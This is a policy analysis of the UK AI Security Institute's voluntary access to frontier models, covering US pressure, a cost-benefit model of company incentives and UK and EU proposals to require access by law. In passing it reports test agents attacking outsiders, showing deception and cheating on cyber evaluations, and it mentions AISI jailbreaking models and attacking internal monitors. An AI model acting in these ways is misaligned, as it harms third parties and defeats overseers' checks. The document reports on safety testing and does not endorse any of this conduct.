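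Companies also needed the same officials' cooperation to sell their models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic was still hoping to offer Mythos 5.1 more widely in September. A quarrel with those officials over AISI could have delayed the wider release, which AISI itself had no power to do.

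The US government was also becoming regularly involved in model launches. On 4 August officials met technology leaders to finalise a security review for new models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review covers only closed models, whose developers control who can use them. AISI can download open models without permission, so the US review covers exactly the models for which AISI needs a company's help.

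The American process is harder to challenge because it is secret. In late June, OpenAI executives were still saying that the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not exist. By September the administration had a framework but would not publish it, and prominent organisations on the left and right signed a letter asking for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework mentions allied testers, or whether the official who spoke of a "policy" was describing a written rule. British ministers may know more from private talks, but they would have struggled to show publicly that a company had gone beyond what Washington required.

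Semafor had already described the American reviews as "nominally voluntary" in June. AISI's access is more literally voluntary, because a company that refuses it does not risk a directive. An American company therefore has a much stronger reason to satisfy the US government when the two governments want different things.

### A lasting loss or a single decision

Keegan McBride, a policy director at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, saw the Mythos 5.1 report as "just the start of what is to come". McBride said a British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats America's lead in AI as a security asset, so it could see a group of foreign institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

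Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also saw a "worrying precedent", but was more concerned about safety than about Britain's position. He pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so leaving it out could mean fewer people find a model's faults, even if American testers get all the time they want. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and the rights of creators, concluded that testing should be compulsory, because an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth".

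The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed British regulation of online speech, and suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Nothing else in the public record supports this. The senior official who defended the request talked about security and the companies' nationality, and made no reported complaint about British speech laws.

The British government described the episode much more calmly. The Cabinet Office pointed to the Astra test and promised that Britain would "continue to test the most advanced models". The Next Web wrote that this left room to see Mythos 5.1 as a one-off decision, and suggested a reasonable way to tell. Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release, but if it did not, and OpenAI also began to withhold models, AISI would be losing the access its work depends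 on.

At first the evidence favoured the pessimists. The next important launches came on 22 September, and two days later Politico reported that the White House wanted both companies to hold models back. This ruled out the theory that the interruption came from a single decision by Anthropic.

The October reversal weakened the prediction of a permanent loss of access, at least in the short term. If the administration had firmly decided to keep new models from allies, it probably would not have changed its mind within weeks because a British minister lobbied it. McBride was looking two years ahead, though, so a few good months can't disprove that forecast. The reversal also left Washington with as much power over access as before. It allowed companies to work with AISI but did not oblige them to, and there is no public sign that the US promised not to repeat the request.

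### Access since October

AISI has certainly regained post-release access to Anthropic's models. On 23 October it published the results of its investigation into the July incident, which compared several models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1, which had been kept from AISI in September, was still a restricted product, so AISI needed Anthropic's agreement to use it. The two organisations were also sharing their findings by then.

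OpenAI also provides good evidence of access before release, since it says AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the November launch. This is the most convincing sign that the reversal was real, because the model was among the most capable at hacking that AISI had ever tested, and a strict American policy would have kept such a model in the United States. The US government may still have tested it first.

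Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the better test of what changed, because Anthropic was the company that had withheld a model. AISI's publications do not show whether it had access to either model before release. On 25 November, its website listed no post about them, but this is weak evidence that it lacked access, because the site also listed nothing about GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI had already tested.

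The other evidence is also weak. Anthropic's cooperation in October makes early access in November more likely. AISI's first Zero Energy results left out Anthropic's models, which makes it less likely, but the omission could reflect the order in which AISI did the work.

| Model | Released | Did AISI have access before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No; it had access by 23 October |
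| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Apparently not, on Kelly's reading of the Politico report; it had access by 23 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Apparently not, on the same reading |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Not established |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes, according to OpenAI |

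## What keeps voluntary cooperation going and what breaks it

AISI's legal powers and testing skills were the same during the interruption of September 2026 as before it, but what companies could expect to lose by working with AISI had changed. A simple calculation separates this expected loss from the other factors in a company's decision and shows how much each would have to change to alter that decision.

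### One launch

If a company gives AISI a model that is almost ready for release, testers may find faults that the company can fix, and the company may earn goodwill from ministers and the public. The company can also expect a delay to the launch and some risk of leaks or bad publicity. It submits the model if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

The figures in this calculation are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose the faults found are worth 2 to the company and goodwill is worth 1, while delay costs 1.5 and the risk of leaks or bad publicity costs 0.5:

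2 + 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = +1

Withholding the model counts as 0, so the company does better by submitting.

Now suppose the company's home government doesn't want foreign testers to see the model yet, as Kelly and others reported about the White House in September 2026. If defying that government lowers the company's total by 3, to −2, the company withholds the model, even though it values AISI's work as much as before.

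An enforceable British penalty of 4 for withholding would lead the company to submit instead, because it would lose 4 by withholding and only 2 by submitting. A penalty below 2 wouldn't change the decision, and neither would a larger one that the company didn't expect Britain to enforce.

| Situation (invented figures) | Result if the company submits | Result if it withholds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
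| Ordinary launch | +1 | 0 | Submit |
| Home government objects | −2 | 0 | Withhold |
| Home government objects, but Britain imposes a penalty of 4 | −2 | −4 | Submit |

The value of AISI's testing to a company depends on which faults the company would otherwise have missed. If other testers would have caught half the faults AISI finds, the value of AISI's findings to the company falls from 2 to 1, and the company gains nothing by submitting its model. If they would have caught more than half, the company withholds the model.

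Delays can grow as more governments want access to a model, which was Nick Clegg's complaint on Meta's behalf in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up organisations like AISI.

Cooperation has already brought companies some bad publicity. After AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents had attacked outsiders during its tests, Scientific American published Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The title named both companies but not AISI, which had given the agents open internet access.

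### Many launches

Companies release new models every few months, so skipping one test could affect later ones. Suppose a rival is about to launch, and the company's loss from a delay rises from 1.5 to 6.5. Submitting the model would then leave the company 4 worse off than skipping the test. But if AISI responds to a skipped test by ending its work with the company, the company loses cooperation worth 1 at every later launch.

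Whether that loss outweighs the gain depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a benefit at the next launch is worth today. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 when it comes at the next launch and 0.81 when it comes at the one after. The value of all later cooperation is therefore

d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d)

Submitting is worthwhile for the company if later cooperation is worth at least 4, which requires d to be at least 0.8. When d is 0.9, later cooperation is worth 9, so the company submits even in a rush. When d is 0.5, it is worth only 1, so the company skips the test.

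A company can have a low discount factor without being impatient, because the factor also reflects the chance that the cooperation will continue. If a company would normally use 0.95 but sees a one in five chance, at each launch, that Washington will end British access for good, its discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is low enough that it skips the test. The White House request may have done some lasting damage even though it was dropped, because companies now know that British access can stop at short notice.

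A fierce race also lowers d, because a company that could fall out of contention by losing this round has less reason to protect its relationship with AISI for later ones. The race increases the immediate gain from skipping a test as well. More frequent launches raise d, because the next benefit comes sooner.

The punishment is the least realistic part of this calculation. AISI would hurt itself by refusing to test a company's models, and there is no public case of it doing so. It worked with Google again after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it published results on Mythos 5.1 less than eight weeks after Anthropic released the model without a British test. If a company expects to lose cooperation for only two launches, it loses less than 2, so it should take the gain of 4 whatever its discount factor. AISI would have to withhold cooperation for at least five launches before the company's loss could exceed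 its gain.

So fear of losing AISI's help probably does little to restrain a company in a hurry. Companies more likely submit models for testing because it is worth having for most launches. This would explain why AISI sees most of the important models but can miss one at an awkward moment.

### How AISI might respond to the risk of exclusion

AISI can make submitting models more attractive to companies by softening its criticism, which reduces the harm from bad publicity, or by offering more useful services. Companies would welcome either, but softer criticism would leave the public less well informed.

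Softening would also be a poor response to American pressure. In the invented figures, even complete silence from AISI would raise the company's total by at most 0.5, from −2 to −1.5. AISI would have given up its credibility, and the company would still withhold the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that formal independence isn't enough for private auditors, because they may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that legal protection for evaluators can reduce their incentive to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. Testers may also adapt their choice of methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) relays a concern that the conditions of outside assessments favour fast, quantitative tests over slower studies of how AI affects people in practice.

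That paper's proposed remedies include pooled or public funding, rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. AISI already has public funding. Rotation would mean sharing the work with other countries' institutes, which would be hard to arrange while companies and the US government are wary of foreign testers. A right to publish would probably help AISI most, because AISI could then tell a company that the decision was not AISI's to make.

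AISI's published work shows little sign of softening, though it can't show what AISI left out. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra within days of the news of the White House request.

AISI has been more conciliatory about rules. On 12 October, the day after the first report that the White House had changed its mind, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In the post, AISI offered to work with developers on better practices and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It may have meant this to reassure companies, though it couldn't have mandated anything and was following up a speech Burnham gave in September. AISI also warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The directors were similarly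 blunt in their letter to Burnham, describing current safety methods as having "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. But criticising the whole industry is less risky for AISI than criticising one company.

AISI is also widening its services. By July it was attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own AI systems, which can help a company long before a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose adding work that needs no company's permission. They want AISI to make Inspect, its free testing software, an industry standard, and to help set requirements for British firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met the requirements.

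This wouldn't make OpenAI or Anthropic any keener to submit a model, but AISI would have more left to do if they stopped. It could also continue testing models whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI lost access to closed models, ministers' knowledge of AI hacking ability would therefore be several months behind, and they would know much less about the closed models' safeguards. Staffing is the main constraint on new services, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI not to overstretch its technical staff.

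### What holds cooperation together

The best evidence is for AISI's skill. It found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and in February 2026 it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But AISI shares some of the tools that give it this advantage. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, and in June AISI released more of the software behind its tests. Sharing these tools is good for safety, but it also helps organisations that could replace AISI.

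Personal trust is harder to document. AISI's staff have met company engineers weekly or daily during some tests, and AISI and Anthropic shared their findings about the July incident after it embarrassed them both. That looks like trust, although they also needed each other's information. Trust between individuals can disappear when they change jobs, as several of AISI's senior staff did in 2026.

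A company has less to lose from a delay if its rivals accept one too, and it looks worse if it is the only one to refuse. Recent events give this some support. After Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because they were voluntary, but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of company pledges, so the American government may deserve some of the credit.

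A broader study points in the same direction. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

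The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is consistent with the idea that leading companies monitor each other, but these are also large developers with more staff to do the work and write it up. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, averaging 17%, perhaps because they saw little reward for security that outsiders can't observe. But Wang and colleagues counted a lack of public evidence as a failure, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the promises had changed what companies did.

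AISI's access seems to have become more regular in the months after ministers retreated from their AI bill in 2025. British experience therefore offers little support for the idea that companies cooperate more when a law is possible because they may hope to avoid something stricter.

American law may matter more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. The paper also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. A company that expects compulsory audits has a reason to get used to outside testers now. But it will want testers whose work counts under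 American law, and a British government institute may not qualify.

### What weakens it

The more companies compete, the more they lose with each day of testing. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers give outside evaluators very little time and limit what they can learn about a model. Haste may also explain why AISI didn't get Gemini 2.5 Pro in time, although Google never gave this as the reason. But OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its launch, even though it launched in the same week as Mythos 5.1.

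Companies also have more substitutes for AISI than they did in 2023. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR employee-like access, was also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others. AISI charges nothing, so a private substitute is less of a burden on a company only if it causes less delay or less trouble with Washington.

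A tester inside the company may also find more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses problems that arise earlier, as the Hugging Face hack did, and risks that depend on a company's procedures. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but its point about timing is sound. That point counts more against relying on a final test than against using AISI, which already works on some safeguards between launches.

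Private testers face conflicts of interest and limits on what they can publish. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have also come under political attack for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. AISI can offer a company the backing of an elected government, which may be worth more as AI becomes a bigger political issue.

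American pressure is the factor with the clearest evidence of weakening voluntary cooperation. AISI apparently did not get early access to models while the White House objected, and OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-6.2 Astra after the objection ended. Nothing else about AISI changed enough in those weeks to explain this, though the sample is only a few launches.

Political change in Britain has done less damage so far. AISI has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. When Burnham announced his AI principles in November, he credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with creating AISI and called the institute "a global asset", according to Byrne's transcript. The American institute has fared worse, and its agreements with the companies have changed.

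### CAISI as a partner and a substitute

CAISI now has agreements with five companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk, CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across the US government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret information.

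In some ways this makes cooperation with AISI easier. A company that has already prepared a reduced-safeguard version for CAISI can give AISI the same version with little extra work. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. When they test together, the company has to organise only one round of testing, which would address much of Clegg's complaint. Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and AISI came out on the same day, so the company evidently didn't see them as alternatives.

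The partnership still works, at least for some models. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. But neither the White House nor any American company had an obvious reason to object to that test, so it doesn't show that CAISI would share an unreleased American model with AISI.

CAISI is also the most complete substitute for AISI. It offers expert government testing, and its classified work gives American companies the secret knowledge that would otherwise be AISI's best advantage over private testers. A company that works only with CAISI runs no risk of offending Washington. xAI has an agreement with CAISI but is not on AISI's published list of partnerships, which includes Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

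AISI is still useful, because a second team with different methods can find faults that the first one missed. But CAISI can't protect AISI from exclusion. The US government controls CAISI and can also put pressure on the companies, so an American objection would probably end AISI's access to a model through both at once.

### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is that a company can give partial access instead of submitting or withholding a model. It might, for example, offer AISI three days with every safeguard switched on. With invented figures again, the faults found might be worth only 0.5, but the company could still gain the full 1 in goodwill. Subtracting 0.2 for delay and 0.1 for other risks leaves +1.2, which is better than the +1 from full access.

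Companies can get as much credit for shallow testing as for thorough testing only if outsiders can't tell the two apart. Outsiders often can't, because companies seldom disclose how long AISI had to test a model or what it could see. Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. If companies had to publish the dates and depth of each test, a token test would earn them less credit.

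A company's decisions also reflect the competing priorities and convictions of the people in it. Its safety staff may want months of testing while its sales staff want to launch immediately, and its leaders may support outside checks because they think it is right to do so. Such convictions can keep cooperation going when the company's expected gains and losses are close, but they didn't keep Mythos 5.1 available to AISI. AISI lost access in the same month that Dario Amodei was calling on governments to "pace the frontier".

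The figures also change. A company that learns how AISI tests may train its next model to do well on those tests, and customers, investors and other governments may react to the results. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that formal models of this kind become unmanageable as the number of different actors and reactions grows. They instead built a simulation with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. When the simulated evaluator kept its test questions private, most scores became a better guide to customers' satisfaction, but a few became a worse one. The paper presents such results as ideas to test rather than predictions, but they still suggest that a sensible change to testing can have side effects that a calculation about one company would miss.

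The calculation also includes only what matters to the company. If a fault helps someone attack a hospital, the patients bear most of the harm, and the company may lose little beyond some customers and its reputation. Testing can therefore be well worth the delay for the public even when the company correctly concludes that it isn't for the company.

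## Proposals to require access by law

When testing a model is worth more to the public than to the company, a government can require it. Since 2024, British MPs and researchers have made several proposals for doing so. They range in strength from publishing the names of companies that withhold a model from testing to creating a regulator that could demand access to a model and keep it off the market.

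### Naming the companies that refuse

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made the mildest proposal in May 2024, a month after Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had yet to give AISI early access. The committee published its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), just before a general election and addressed it to the next government. Its chair, Greg Clark, urged that government to publish the names of developers that withheld new models from pre-release testing, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. The committee also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if existing regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, as Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported.

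Clark believed that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit their new models, but the published statement contains no such agreement. A company named for not submitting its models could therefore have answered that it had broken no promise. Still, naming companies needs no Act of Parliament, works on foreign companies, and could start immediately.

In January 2026, however, Narayan, the AI minister, declined to disclose which models AISI could use. The Financial Times unintentionally tested the effect of naming companies in September, when it reported that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was in the headlines for weeks, but there is no sign that the publicity got AISI the model any sooner. Naming would probably work better on a company that had merely been careless or in a hurry than on one that was worried about its own government.

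### A regulator that could demand a model

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, went much further in a report of 13 July 2026. It called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release, and intervene when someone identifies a harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute thought highly of AISI's technical ability but found it "disconnected from regulatory action".

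A power to compel access would have helped with Mythos 5.1, which AISI didn't get. It would have made no difference with Fable 5, because AISI tested that model before release and, according to a peer, found ways round its safeguards. A power to set conditions would have helped there, for example by requiring Anthropic to fix the worst faults and let AISI check the fixes before the launch.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a position close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's and proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the development of the most advanced AI. Such a regulator sets general aims and lets companies choose how to meet them, which suits a field in which a test can become too easy within months. However, a company may not know whether it has done enough, and the regulator may struggle to prove that a company has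 fallen short.

Most British regulators deal with uses of AI in their own sectors, such as medicine or finance. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that this leaves out dangers from the models themselves, which might help someone hack a bank or evade human control. Ritchie's remedies range from better safeguards to preventing some models from being built. Ritchie also points out that AISI, which some people think already does this job, can only advise.

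The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, also calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, but in response to different problems. The committee of MPs and peers had heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and cameras that recognise people's faces in public without their consent. It wants to ban the most dangerous uses, regulate the others according to their risk, and punish companies that damage people's rights. It also thinks developers can too easily pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

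Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including duties of due diligence for developers. Such a duty would normally require a company to look for risks and deal with them, but not necessarily to show an unreleased model to anyone. The committee also discusses prior approval for high-risk activities and testing by regulators before AI systems reach the market, so its proposed regulator might need early access to some systems. But a body set up mainly to prevent discrimination and protect privacy would need quite different staff from one that judges whether a model can break into a network.

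### *Guardrails for growth*

The most detailed case for new powers over frontier models comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 13 October 2026 it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how their companies worked with AISI. AISI and senior officials appeared last.

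Five weeks later, in *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee praises what AISI has achieved through cooperation but objects to relying on cooperation. A company that shares every model this year can stop next year, and no minister can require it to continue.

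As well as access, the committee wants independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, compulsory reporting of incidents, and tighter controls on how companies use models internally. Controls on internal use would cover cases like the Hugging Face hack, which a right to examine finished models would not.

Another gap is the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Without it, the state could demand access to a model, find something alarming and still be unable to stop its release. Charlie Maynard had raised this with Narayan in July: "We cannot stop those models going out, can we?" Narayan agreed, but said that Britain couldn't stop highly capable Chinese models either, and that trying to stop models was a "pretty challenging" approach.

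Narayan's answer is convincing for models whose weights anyone can download, but much weaker for the closed models that AISI tests before release. Developers run those closed models on their own computers and can switch them off, as Anthropic did for every customer in June after a letter from the American commerce secretary. The committee treats downloadable models as a separate problem, which it calls "irreversible release", and wants stronger safeguards for them.

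Banning a closed model in Britain would still have a limited effect. British customers couldn't use it, but a criminal in another country could use it to attack a British hospital. A ban would protect people better from a model that harms its own users than from hackers.

The committee doesn't expect one law to be enough. It suggests that Britain may need targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The committee is probably right about the problem, but putting all of this in place would be slow. The short bill that ministers abandoned in 2025 would have dealt with access first, and a government that wanted quick results could still do that.

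### Whether AISI should become the regulator

The committee stresses that AISI "is not a regulator", and its reasoning favours keeping testing separate from regulation. AISI can measure how often a model succeeds at hacking a network, but how much of that risk the public should accept is a political question. The committee wants the government to decide it and answer to Parliament for the decision. It also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and recruitment that have made AISI's work possible, both of which could suffer if AISI's testers also imposed fines.

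The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends turning AISI into an independent technical body, at arm's length from ministers, that would improve tests, promote international standards and support outside assessments. It argues that regulation would threaten AISI's "status as a trusted, independent technical body". The institute still supported a narrow bill on frontier safety, but wanted it to leave technical details, such as the terms of access, to be decided later.

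The campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. It points out that the government had already promised, in its response to an earlier plan for AI, to put AISI on a statutory footing. Keeping that promise would not necessarily make AISI a regulator, because Parliament can establish a body in law without giving it any power over companies.

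ControlAI's proposal has a large practical advantage over creating a separate regulator. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and AISI already employs many of those willing to work for the British state. A separate regulator would need some of the same people, if only to understand AISI's reports, and would most likely recruit them from AISI.

As a compromise, Parliament could give AISI a legal right of access to models but leave decisions about restricting them to ministers or a regulator. AISI would no longer depend on companies' permission, and companies would still deal with testers who couldn't fine them. Britain already separates these roles in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain access to wreckage, records and witnesses, but it doesn't punish airlines or ground their aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates them.

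| Proposal | Access to models | Power over a release | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024 | Publish the names of companies that don't submit models | None at first | Ministers |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2026 | Compulsory | Set conditions and intervene over harms | A dedicated regulator |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Due diligence by developers; prior approval considered for high-risk activities | Ban the most dangerous uses | A new AI regulator |
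| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Fill the gap in statutory powers | Restrict or halt deployment | Government decides which risks are acceptable; AISI is not the regulator |
| ControlAI | Part of a wider power to oversee companies | Enforce safety standards | AISI |
| Tony Blair Institute | A narrow bill, with details settled later | Not AISI's job | AISI stays technical |

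### The government's position

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. The minister argued that no country outside the United States had obtained early access to models by law, while Britain had obtained it by building a team worth working with. Narayan called this using "state capacity" instead of regulation, and asked why Britain should switch from a mechanism that was delivering what it wanted.

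Narayan, the minister, called Britain's access "very tenuous". He did not rule out a statute and said that one might at some point be a helpful improvement. Maynard quoted a government report on possible futures for AI, which warned of "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Narayan answered that an existential scenario was unlikely but serious enough to prepare for, mainly by understanding the models and making the country more resilient.

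Events then weakened the case for keeping access voluntary. At the end of July, agents in AISI's tests attacked outsiders. In early August, eWeek reported that Narayan still defended voluntary testing and would not rule out legislation. On 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the minister whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face hack. Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The White House's request to withhold models from AISI became public the next day, so by then the arrangement Narayan had praised in July was failing to give AISI at least some new models.

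The government has since shifted its emphasis to international regulation. By 11 October, according to Butcher, it was preparing to call for this as well as tougher security at home. Burnham's four principles of 30 November include independent checks on developers. In Byrne's transcript, the prime minister presents them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which falls well short of a British legal duty to hand over a model. An international agreement would bind more of the important companies but, unlike a British Act, would need the American government's consent.

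The October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest thing to a domestic law requiring access. If it follows the plan ministers were exploring in September, it will let the government restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. That power would not by itself require developers to submit models before release or to supply versions with reduced safeguards. Ministers would need another way to learn of a threat, and their best source would still be AISI's voluntary tests.

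The business committee promised in October to compare the bill's new protections with what it was hearing about safety testing and incident reporting. A month later it still listed access, incident reporting and the power to halt a model among the gaps, partly because the bill had not yet become law. The list therefore doesn't show how far the bill would close those gaps.

### What the EU can demand

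The EU already has the kind of power that British committees are asking for. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to provide access to it, including its source code. The office can do this to check compliance with the Act when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

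If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A company that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office the power to investigate models, but the Act doesn't set up a routine government test before each launch. AISI often sees a model while the company can still change it, which is better for fixing faults. The AI Office could get access to a model even if its developer didn't want to cooperate, which AISI can't do. Ideally, a government would see models early and also be able to require access.

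The European power is hard to judge because it is new. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, after Narayan's comparison with other countries. By December, it had been able to enforce them for four months.

One case from that period suggests that a law covering only models on the local market gives a government little power to require access to models that haven't been released there. In September, ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had still not received Mythos 5.1. The Act applies to companies that put their models on the European market, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The case doesn't show that the law failed, because ENISA is separate from the AI Office and doesn't have that office's powers under Article 92.

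### Enforcing a duty on foreign companies

A British law would face the same difficulty. The business committee accepts that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies that share models early was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". This slightly understates Britain's position, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

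Governments often impose conditions on foreign companies that want to sell to their citizens. An American drug company can't sell a medicine in Britain without approval, wherever it made the drug. A law could likewise make access for AISI a condition of offering a frontier model to British customers, with fines for companies that didn't comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, staff and government business in Britain, so they would find a fine hard to ignore.

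The effect of an access law would depend heavily on how Parliament defined a model. In September, British customers could buy Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, although both use the same underlying model. If the law had applied to each product separately, Anthropic could legally have withheld Mythos 5.1. If it had covered the model underlying any product sold in Britain, AISI could have demanded a version with reduced safeguards before Fable 5.1 went on sale.

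The law would also need to specify the depth and timing of access. AISI had access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but MPs still complained about the quality of the tests. A duty to provide "access" without specifying the model version or the number of days would be as vague as Sunak's 2023 announcement, even though companies could be penalised for breaching it.

None of these proposals would reach a Chinese developer that publishes its weights online and has no business in Britain. AISI can test such models without permission if it has the time, but it would normally start after their release. Compulsion would therefore fall on the companies that already cooperate most. They could fairly complain about that, although their models have generally been the most capable.

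### Delayed and withheld releases

Companies might respond to a new duty to give access by launching models late in the UK, or not at all. The best evidence on how often companies delay or withhold models is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 7% of these releases were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11% in the EU.

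The study tentatively attributes 56 of its 68 cases of delay or non-release mainly to regulation, so the worry has some basis. But the main regulatory barrier was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. This is little reassurance, because the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period and were not yet enforceable.

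Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the wording of the law can't explain much of the gap between 7% and 11%. GovAI thinks the likely reason is that European regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they applied to language models. A British testing law might therefore cause few delays if it set clear deadlines, but many if it were vague.

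Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU, the highest rates of the four companies. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used capability index. The EU once waited 71 days for the app version of such a model, Claude 3 Opus, although European software developers could use it straight away. Delays became rarer over time, and the study found none for models on general release in the first five months of 2026.

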